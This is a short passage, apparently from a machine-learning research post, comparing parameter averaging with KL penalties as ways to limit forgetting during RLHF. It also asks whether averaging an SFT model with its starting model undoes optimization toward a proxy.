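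Another option is to average the parameters of the trained and starting models. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared this with KL penalties of three strengths as ways to stop reinforcement learning from erasing older abilities. Stronger penalties helped somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting. Averaging an SFT model with π0 might similarly undo some selection, but the experiment measured forgetting, not how much optimization towards a proxy remained.
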